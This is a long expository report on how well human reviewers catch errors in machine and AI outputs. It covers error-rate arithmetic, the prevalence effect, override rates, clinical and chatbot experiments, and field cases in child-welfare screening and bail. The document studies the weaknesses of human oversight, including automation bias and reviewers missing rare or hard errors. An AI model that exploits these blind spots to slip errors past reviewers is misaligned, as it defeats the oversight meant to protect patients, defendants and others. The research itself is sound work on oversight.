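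To estimate how much this adjustment would help the reviewer in the example, we can assume, as the simplest version of the theory does, that the evidence of error she perceives follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. At a machine error rate of 10 percent, her best threshold gives a hit rate of 42 percent and a false alarm rate of 1.8 percent, which lowers the error rate to 7.4 percent. At 1 percent, it gives a hit rate of only 7 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.04 percent, so her review no longer raises the error rate but lowers it only to 0.97 percent. Danzig called the benefit of a human in the loop "little and declining", and this calculation suggests that it would decline as machines improved even if the reviewers got no worse.

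### When one mistake costs more than another

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that leaving a machine error in place is k times as bad as spoiling a correct output. Review is then worthwhile if k × h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e.

If the tool for reading head scans clears 1,000 patients and misses a bleed in ten, the reviewer from the example orders a second scan for six of those ten and for about 50 patients who have no bleed. Review therefore raises the number of mistakes from ten to about 54, made up of four missed bleeds and about 50 unnecessary scans. But it is worthwhile if missing a bleed is more than 8.25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and most doctors would say it is far worse than that.

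Breast screening shows the same thing on a large scale. Cancer is present in about 0.3 percent of screening mammograms, so a machine that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about three times in a thousand. Radiologists make more mistakes because they call back many healthy women, but no hospital would replace them with a machine that misses every cancer.

The harm from a wrong override can also count against review. If an air-defence system correctly labels an aircraft as friendly and an officer overrides it and fires, his mistake may be worse than most of those he is there to prevent. In that case k is below 1, and he needs an even higher ratio of hits to false alarms than the table gives.

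Checking takes time too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial figures that another AI had extracted from company statements. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error (27/600). A single lookup caught 32 percent of the planted errors, so by the same arithmetic it would save time if more than about 1.6 percent of drafts had one. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and no human reviewers, but an employer faces the same choice when deciding how much time a person should spend checking.

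### When the answer is more than yes or no

Rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the other, so Petrov could correct the report of an attack without knowing what had gone wrong with the satellite. Many reviewers have a harder task because rejecting one answer leaves several others. A caseworker, for example, may see that a benefit payment is too low and still work out the wrong amount herself.

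If the reviewer finds the right answer for a share r of the errors she catches, the error rate after review is e(1 − hr) + (1 − e)f. If r is 50 percent, the reviewer from the example would raise a 10 percent error rate to 11.5 percent, even though she catches most of the machine's mistakes.

The reviewer might do better to send doubtful outputs back than to replace them with her own answers. Out of 1,000 outputs, she would stop 105, including 60 of the 100 errors, and let the other 40 errors through. Someone would then have to redo all 105, including the 45 that were already right. This is reasonable for benefit payments, where there is usually time to redo a decision, but it would work poorly for incoming missiles, where there is little.

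The formula is even harder to apply to written documents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a known set. A law firm could still measure what share of its AI-drafted filings contained a serious error before and after review. But the paper is right that a lawyer could not tell from those rates whether a particular filing was sound.

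Reviewers can also catch some kinds of error much more often than others, which a single hit rate doesn't show. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment that found little difference between omissions and factual errors. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of each. One would expect reviewers to catch fewer omissions, since a lawyer, for example, can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Perhaps the physicians knew what such a message ought to contain, while a lawyer in an unfamiliar area of law might not know which precedents to look for.

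### Why reviewers catch fewer errors than their accuracy suggests

Someone who gets 90 percent of cases right on her own will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of a machine's errors, because people and machines tend to fail on the same hard cases.

Suppose that out of 1,000 scans, 800 are easy and 200 are blurred. The radiologist and the machine both read every easy scan correctly and get half of the blurred ones wrong, so each is 90 percent accurate. All 100 of the machine's errors are on blurred scans, where the radiologist is right half the time. If she replaces the machine's reading with her own whenever they differ, she corrects 50 of its errors and changes 50 of its correct readings to wrong ones. Her hit rate is 50 percent, and the error rate is still 10 percent.

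This example assumes that her mistakes on blurred scans are unrelated to the machine's. If the same shadow misleads both, her hit rate will be even lower. It may also fall as the machine improves, because developers are likely to remove the easy errors before the hard ones.

A reviewer gains from working with the machine only if she makes different mistakes from it or knows when to defer to it. Gaube and colleagues use *synergy* only for pairs that outperform both the person and the machine working alone. The condition for h/f tests only whether the pair beats the machine. Suppose a radiologist has an error rate of 6 percent alone, the machine has a rate of 10 percent, and the two together have a rate of 8.5 percent. The pair meets the condition, but the hospital would have fewer errors if the radiologist worked alone.

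Experiments with planted errors can overestimate the hit rate for this reason. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) simulated their machine's outputs so that the cases it got wrong would be no harder than the rest. That is good experimental design, but a real machine's errors are probably harder to catch than these simulated ones. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that the experts could not have verified from the video, which would similarly raise the measured sensitivity.

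### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first study of this effect in visual search found that the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40 percent or more among untrained people when at most one picture in ten had a target.

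Trained people show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic, at 20 percent compared with 27 in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

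The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists believed the clinic's patients were real, which should have made them more careful there.

Most of the evidence suggests that rarity changes people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

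The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and people began to see the rare category where it was absent. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for reviewers, who seldom learn whether they were right. Giving reviewers feedback could teach them what the machine's errors look like, but it could also keep reminding them that there is usually nothing to find.

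Inattention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task, based on an experiment with 60 participants. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that sensitivity hardly changes, since inattention should make people worse at telling targets from everything else.

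These studies concern targets in pictures, and a machine's errors may be different. Matzen and colleagues tested machine errors directly by asking people to find a T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated machine that drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. People found about 74 percent of the Ts without the machine, and fewer when the machine was present but had missed the T. When there was no T and the machine boxed another shape, people only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Nearly everyone did when the machine was often wrong, but they did so less often when it was right 95 percent of the time.

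Later experiments in the same series gave mixed results, and in one of them people noticed false boxes more often when the machine was more accurate. The 95 percent condition also had only two errors of each kind per person. So reviewers probably become worse at catching a machine's errors as those errors become rarer, but this is not certain.

The prevalence effect does not necessarily make review harmful. A higher threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the hit rate, and when all errors cost the same, that is the right adjustment to a machine that rarely errs. The danger is that people make the same adjustment when a missed error would be a disaster. Rewards can partly counteract the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity still mattered more than reward.

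Adding reviewers may not help if the rarity of errors influences them all in the same way. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and majority votes of seven students appeared to miss even more. This is because a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer catches fewer than half. If three reviewers each catch an error independently with probability p, a majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so three reviewers who each catch 30 percent of errors would catch only about 22 percent by majority vote.

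### Why the override rate proves little

Organisations often record how many outputs their reviewers override, because overrides are easy to count. The override rate is eh + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs she overrides. The rate therefore combines her corrections with her mistakes.

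Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases and two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases. Anna catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct output, so she overrides 50 cases and cuts the error rate to 5 percent. Ben also overrides 50 cases, so their manager would see the same override rate for both. But Ben overrides 5 percent of outputs whether they are right or wrong, as if at random. Only five of the outputs he overrides were wrong, so he raises the error rate to 14 percent.

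A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 5 to 2 percent after a software update, the machine may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. If overrides rise, the machine may have become worse, or the reviewers may have become more suspicious of it. An override target would be harmful with someone like Ben, who could meet it without reading the cases.

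For yes-or-no decisions, the manager could learn more by checking which overrides were right. All 50 of Anna's overrides were right, so she removed 50 errors. Ben got five right and 45 wrong, so he added a net 40 errors. With this check, the manager can tell whether review lowered the number of errors, even without knowing the machine's error rate.

The errors that reviewers miss are among the outputs they approve, so counting them means rechecking approved outputs. This takes much more work when the machine makes few errors. If 1 percent of the machine's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct outputs would approve about 945 of every 1,000 outputs, and four of those would be wrong. An auditor would have to recheck about 2,400 approved outputs to find ten errors. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding mammograms for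 which they already knew the answer.

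## Experiments on people who review machine outputs

Experimenters can count the errors a reviewer misses because they decide beforehand which outputs will be wrong. They have found that people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, sometimes in the same session.

### How people and AI perform together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The method probably exaggerates this shortfall a little. If people and the AI are about equally good, luck decides which scores higher in a particular experiment, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

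Combining people with AI improved results where people outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI outperformed people. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was 73 percent accurate and accuracy fell when people made the final decision. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can often tell when another answer is wrong, while people who are bad at it have little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

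Organisations often buy a machine because it outperforms their staff. In experiments where the machine outperformed the people, the two together did worse than the machine alone. This result fits Danzig's expectation that humans in the loop will become less useful. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and some of those differences may explain part of the pattern.

The type of task also mattered. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of humans and AI often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative tasks. Approving or rejecting an output is a decision, so the gains on creative tasks offer little reassurance about human review. All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so none of them tested the models people use today.

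In later syntheses, researchers have looked for ways to close the gap. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that people may need to find out which answers were right, and Haag's suggests that explanations alone add little.

### A heart-sound program that got worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice when a reliable program started to malfunction. The 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the program for each recording.

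The researchers told participants that the program was 96 percent accurate, but had set its recommendations themselves. Nine of the first ten recommendations were right, then six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

In the first block, participants were right 81 percent of the time and the program 90 percent. Their error rate was almost double the program's, so they must have rejected some of its correct recommendations. The share they rejected was between 9.5 percent, if they never caught the program's one mistake, and about 21 percent, if they always caught it.

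By the last block, participants were right only 58 percent of the time. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they caught 58 percent of the errors. They would have caught 50 percent by tossing a coin.

Once the program became unreliable, participants outperformed it, so their review had some benefit, but they did worse than doctors working without it. After the session, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the program had become less reliable. When asked directly whether they had noticed any changes, 18 said yes.

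### Forming a view first

A popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*, and the hope is that people who have already thought about a case will treat the machine's answer as a second opinion. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants classified each recording before they saw the machine's recommendation, and could then change their answer.

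It did not help overall. In the last block, this group was 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap alone could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

The group's first answers, given before seeing the recommendation, were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so in the last block its members changed right answers to wrong ones. Unlike the air-defence officer, they had already made their own assessment without the machine when they changed their answers.

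Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants came to doubt themselves more quickly than they doubted the program. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers were as good as before. This self-doubt is somewhat reasonable, because if a program is right 96 percent of the time and a doctor disagrees with it once, she is probably the one who is wrong. After a long run of disagreements, a broken program becomes the better explanation, but few participants seem to have concluded this.

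The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness might have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures might have contributed too. Neither explanation fits very well, because the people who gave the first answers were equally tired and saw the same pictures. The sample is small, though, and a doctor with a real patient would have had much more information than a recording provides.

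Other evidence favours forming a view first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their minds, especially when a language model's explanation came first. The heart-sound program gave only a one-word recommendation, so forming a view first may protect people better against a persuasive argument than against a reputation for accuracy.

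### Following wrong advice

Doctors may follow a language model's mistakes even after training in how to question it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

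The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the difference on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference may be help that the second group missed and the rest harm from the errors.

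*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows both kinds of failure. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
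|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how many readers made an error by following the machine. The results in the middle column are not very good either. A reader who gets a mammogram wrong when the suggestion is right must have rejected the suggestion, and all three groups did this about a fifth of the time. Experience made readers much better at resisting wrong suggestions without making them any more likely to reject right ones.

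Under the previous section's condition for when review helps, the very experienced readers would improve on the machine's ratings if it was wrong more than about 28 percent of the time. The inexperienced readers would improve on them only if the machine was wrong more than half the time, and no hospital should buy a machine with that error rate.

Wrong advice also does more harm to people who would have done well without it, and right advice helps them less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a study by Sarah Jabbour's team in which deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points, while ordinary predictions with explanations raised it by more than four.

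### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people follow bad advice from a machine differently than bad advice from a colleague. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and others saw one that deserved 2, which made it too lenient. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grader.

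Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, but only when the 5 was too harsh. In that case, their own marks were on average 1.58 points away from the fair mark if the label named the AI and 1.38 if it named a colleague. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

Most of the teachers' failure to correct errors was unrelated to AI. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague removed only about half of a three-point error, although they could see which answers were right. When the source was labelled as AI, they left a further tenth of the original error uncorrected.

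Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that a strict AI grader was competent. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, whether the grader was strict or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice, sometimes wrong, that was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse, and the study found no effect of the label on accuracy. People seem to stay close to an answer they have already been shown, whatever its source. If so, replacing the machine with a junior colleague would not make the reviewer much better at catching errors.

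### Rejecting right advice

Rejecting correct advice is harder to notice than following incorrect advice. A doctor who ignores a correct suggestion often makes the same mistake she would have made without it, and nobody blames how she used the machine.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use a language model as well as their usual reference works. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who had it gained almost none of that advantage. We can't tell how much good advice they rejected, because they wrote their own questions for the model and some may never have gotten its best answer.

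*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gives more direct evidence. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI gave a high probability to every severe case. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate was 20.6 percent without the AI and only slightly lower with it. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is deceptively low, and they kept making them when the AI pointed to the right diagnosis. This is partly excusable because the AI also flagged a few moderate cases. The AI did make their reading faster and more consistent, so a hospital that measured only speed and consistency would have considered it a success.

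A researcher told MIT IDE in an interview that an AI reading X-rays alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of radiologists, but that giving radiologists its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Their judgments did move towards the AI's, so some must have become worse as others improved.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore trust a machine too little and check it too little at the same time. Warning her to be more sceptical might make her check more, but it would also make her give the machine's predictions even less weight.

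### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately using a tool for part of a task, such as a calculator for a sum. Across their experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

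Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it a little over half the time, and when they did, they followed about 80 percent of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than the people without it (77 percent compared with 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

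The 80 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The group without the chatbot also scored low, which shows that many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also inferred the state of mind they call "surrender" from people's answers, and some participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

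Copying the chatbot was a reasonable strategy. Someone who always did so would have got about half of the puzzles right, slightly more than people managed alone, and most people would expect a chatbot to do well on short puzzles. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

### What moves people from one failure to the other

Shaw and Nave report separately how people treated the chatbot's right and wrong answers. This helps to show whether a change in conditions makes people better at telling the two apart or just more suspicious of both. The table covers only the puzzles for which people consulted the chatbot.

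| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Review helps if the chatbot's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 44% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | 54% |
| Third experiment, no rewards | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

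The last column applies the condition from the previous section and assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. But about a quarter did not, so the real thresholds are higher. Even the best group would make a chatbot with a 10 percent error rate less accurate.

Time pressure seems to have made people reject more right answers without catching many more wrong ones, though the difference was not statistically significant and some of the apparent rejections may be people who ran out of time. Time pressure clearly made it harder to correct a wrong answer. Across the experiments, people under time pressure rejected and corrected only 6.2 percent of the wrong answers they received. Time pressure also made the chatbot more valuable when it was right. Among people who had 30 seconds per puzzle, regular users scored 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent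 when it was wrong, while people who used it at most once scored 34.0 percent. Organisations that are short of time therefore benefit most from an accurate machine, but their reviewers are also the least able to correct its errors.

Rewards and feedback together reduced both failures. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the other participants did, and fewer right ones. Because they received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

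Rewards and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Participants who received them solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles they attempted without the chatbot, but 45.5 percent of those for which it had a wrong answer, a loss of about 19 percentage points. The loss was about 12 points for the other participants. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from people working harder in general, not from greater resistance to bad advice.

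Expertise usually helps people resist wrong AI outputs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, as the mammogram experiment also found. The review also says that people defer more when an output is harder to check. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, and the cardiologists repeated their mistakes despite being specialists. Familiarity with technology may not help either. In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues detected no effect among the other teachers, though the difference between the two groups was uncertain.

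The effect of seeing a machine make mistakes is less clear. Shaw and Nave cite two older findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people often use an algorithm less after seeing it err. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's in structured tasks. Both findings can be true if people start out trusting a machine and lose that trust when they see it fail.

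People have to see a program fail before they lose much trust in it. In the heart-sound trial, average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale as the program's accuracy dropped from 90 percent to zero. Nobody told the participants which recommendations were wrong, so they had no obvious failures to react to. Even when the evidence is available, people may learn slowly from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

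A machine's earlier successes can make its later errors harder to see. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on a system that gave direct answers than on one that helped them think. When the system began to give wrong answers, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The quick, direct answers that organisations want may therefore make reviewers less careful.

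### What experiments can and can't show

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, but real reviewers do the job for years. Over time, a reviewer might learn where her machine tends to fail. She might also stop checking its outputs, or lose skills she no longer practises. A short experiment captures little of either process, so it could make reviewers look better or worse than they are.

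The machines in these experiments made errors far more often than most organisations would accept. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, the recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong in half of one group's cases, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 cases out of 40. Researchers need many errors because a single error per session would show very little about what share a person catches. But because of the prevalence effect, reviewers of a good machine may catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did. However, the puzzles' wrong answers were deliberately tempting, so an ordinary machine's mistakes may sometimes be easier to spot.

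Participants also had little at stake. Each teacher's completed survey earned 50 cents for charity, and no patient depended on the heart-sound classifications. If 20 cents, a lottery entry and some feedback can double the share of wrong answers people reject, a doctor who might be sued could reject even more. But she might also find it safer to agree with the machine, since it is easier to defend a mistake that the software also made. Personal danger doesn't guarantee attention either. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. They may have assumed that a carmaker would not put them in danger.

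Reviewers in real practice can often get more information by examining the patient, calling a colleague or waiting for another test. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor who can order a scan may recover from wrong advice that would have misled her in a written case, but not if she has no time to order one or sees no reason to doubt the machine.

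The age of the models matters less for some of these results than for others. The researchers wrote the heart-sound recommendations by hand, and the mammogram suggestions did not come from a working AI. These experiments measure how people respond to a recommendation, which a better model would not directly change. Model age matters more in comparisons such as the one by Goh and colleagues, where the model already outscored the doctors who worked without it. A stronger model would probably have a larger lead.

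## Human review at work in courts, agencies, hospitals and war

Professional reviewers usually know the work better than participants in experiments, and they can often look things up. But their records are harder to interpret because no researcher planted the machine's errors and recorded where they were. An agency can count how often its staff overrode the machine without knowing how often those overrides were correct.

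### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced the best field evidence in favour of human review. The county's call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family. The county later discovered that the program had misread some of those records and shown wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

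Screeners often corrected for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent otherwise. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among the families they visited in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

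Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly noticed them only at the top of the scale. The program labelled a call "mandatory" if it scored the child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call. Screeners overrode 43 percent of the labels that were wrong, compared with 34 percent of all "mandatory" labels.

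Those two figures are the closest available measures of a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and they are not very far apart. The false alarm rate is probably lower than it looks, because a correct score doesn't always call for an investigation. A family with a long history may correctly get a high score even when the caller's complaint is trivial, and the screener is then right to drop the complaint.

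The screeners had information that the score lacked. They had heard the call, and they could see the correct entries in the county's records system. The faulty program often read those entries as zero, so it might count no earlier reports about a family that had several. The screeners apparently corrected many scores without realising that the program was broken, much as Petrov rejected a false alarm without knowing that sunlight had caused it.

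The screeners had also learned to read the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would do as well. If new screeners learn the job with the score in front of them, the county could gradually lose the skill that protected it from this fault, even if no individual screener gets worse.

Screeners investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling because the rate for such calls had risen from 58 to 71 percent after the county introduced the tool, so the tool must have changed somebody's behaviour. Perhaps screeners learned from it to take the records more seriously. Or perhaps the largest errors happened to fall on families whose calls sounded alarming anyway, in which case screeners had less to detect than it appears from the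 figures.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. By law, these judges must release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. An algorithm recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

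These rates don't show which overrides were right. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's practice of assigning judges to cases more or less at random. If a judge releases 80 percent of her defendants, the fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Otherwise a lenient judge would look careless merely for releasing more people. The judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would release, so their misconduct has to be estimated. Because the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them, the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. Extending the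 line to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant were released.

By this measure, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent outperformed the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them.

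The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them either. They had about the same years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

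The results depend on extending those lines correctly and on assuming that judges aim only to prevent misconduct. The second assumption is reasonable here because the law allows no other aim. The findings were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent arrests.

The judges' poor record is compatible with the screeners' good one. The screeners were correcting a broken program and could find its mistakes in the records in front of them. The judges were second-guessing a working algorithm's predictions of what people would do, which they could not check against a file. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Likewise, the doctors in the heart-sound trial did worse than the program while it worked and better than it once it failed.

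### Trials that hid the score from some judges

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a recommendation affected a judge's decisions about whether to demand cash bail from people after their arrest. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores calculated from a person's age and criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

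Seeing the recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions. They differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge could not see it and in 24.5 percent when the judge could. Override rates alone can therefore be misleading. A court that recorded only the cases where the recommendation was visible would find 75.5 percent agreement and might conclude that the judge was deferring to the machine, but the judge would have agreed about 70 percent of the time without seeing it.

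*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, also found little overall effect. But there were tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. An average effect near zero can therefore hide important changes for particular groups.

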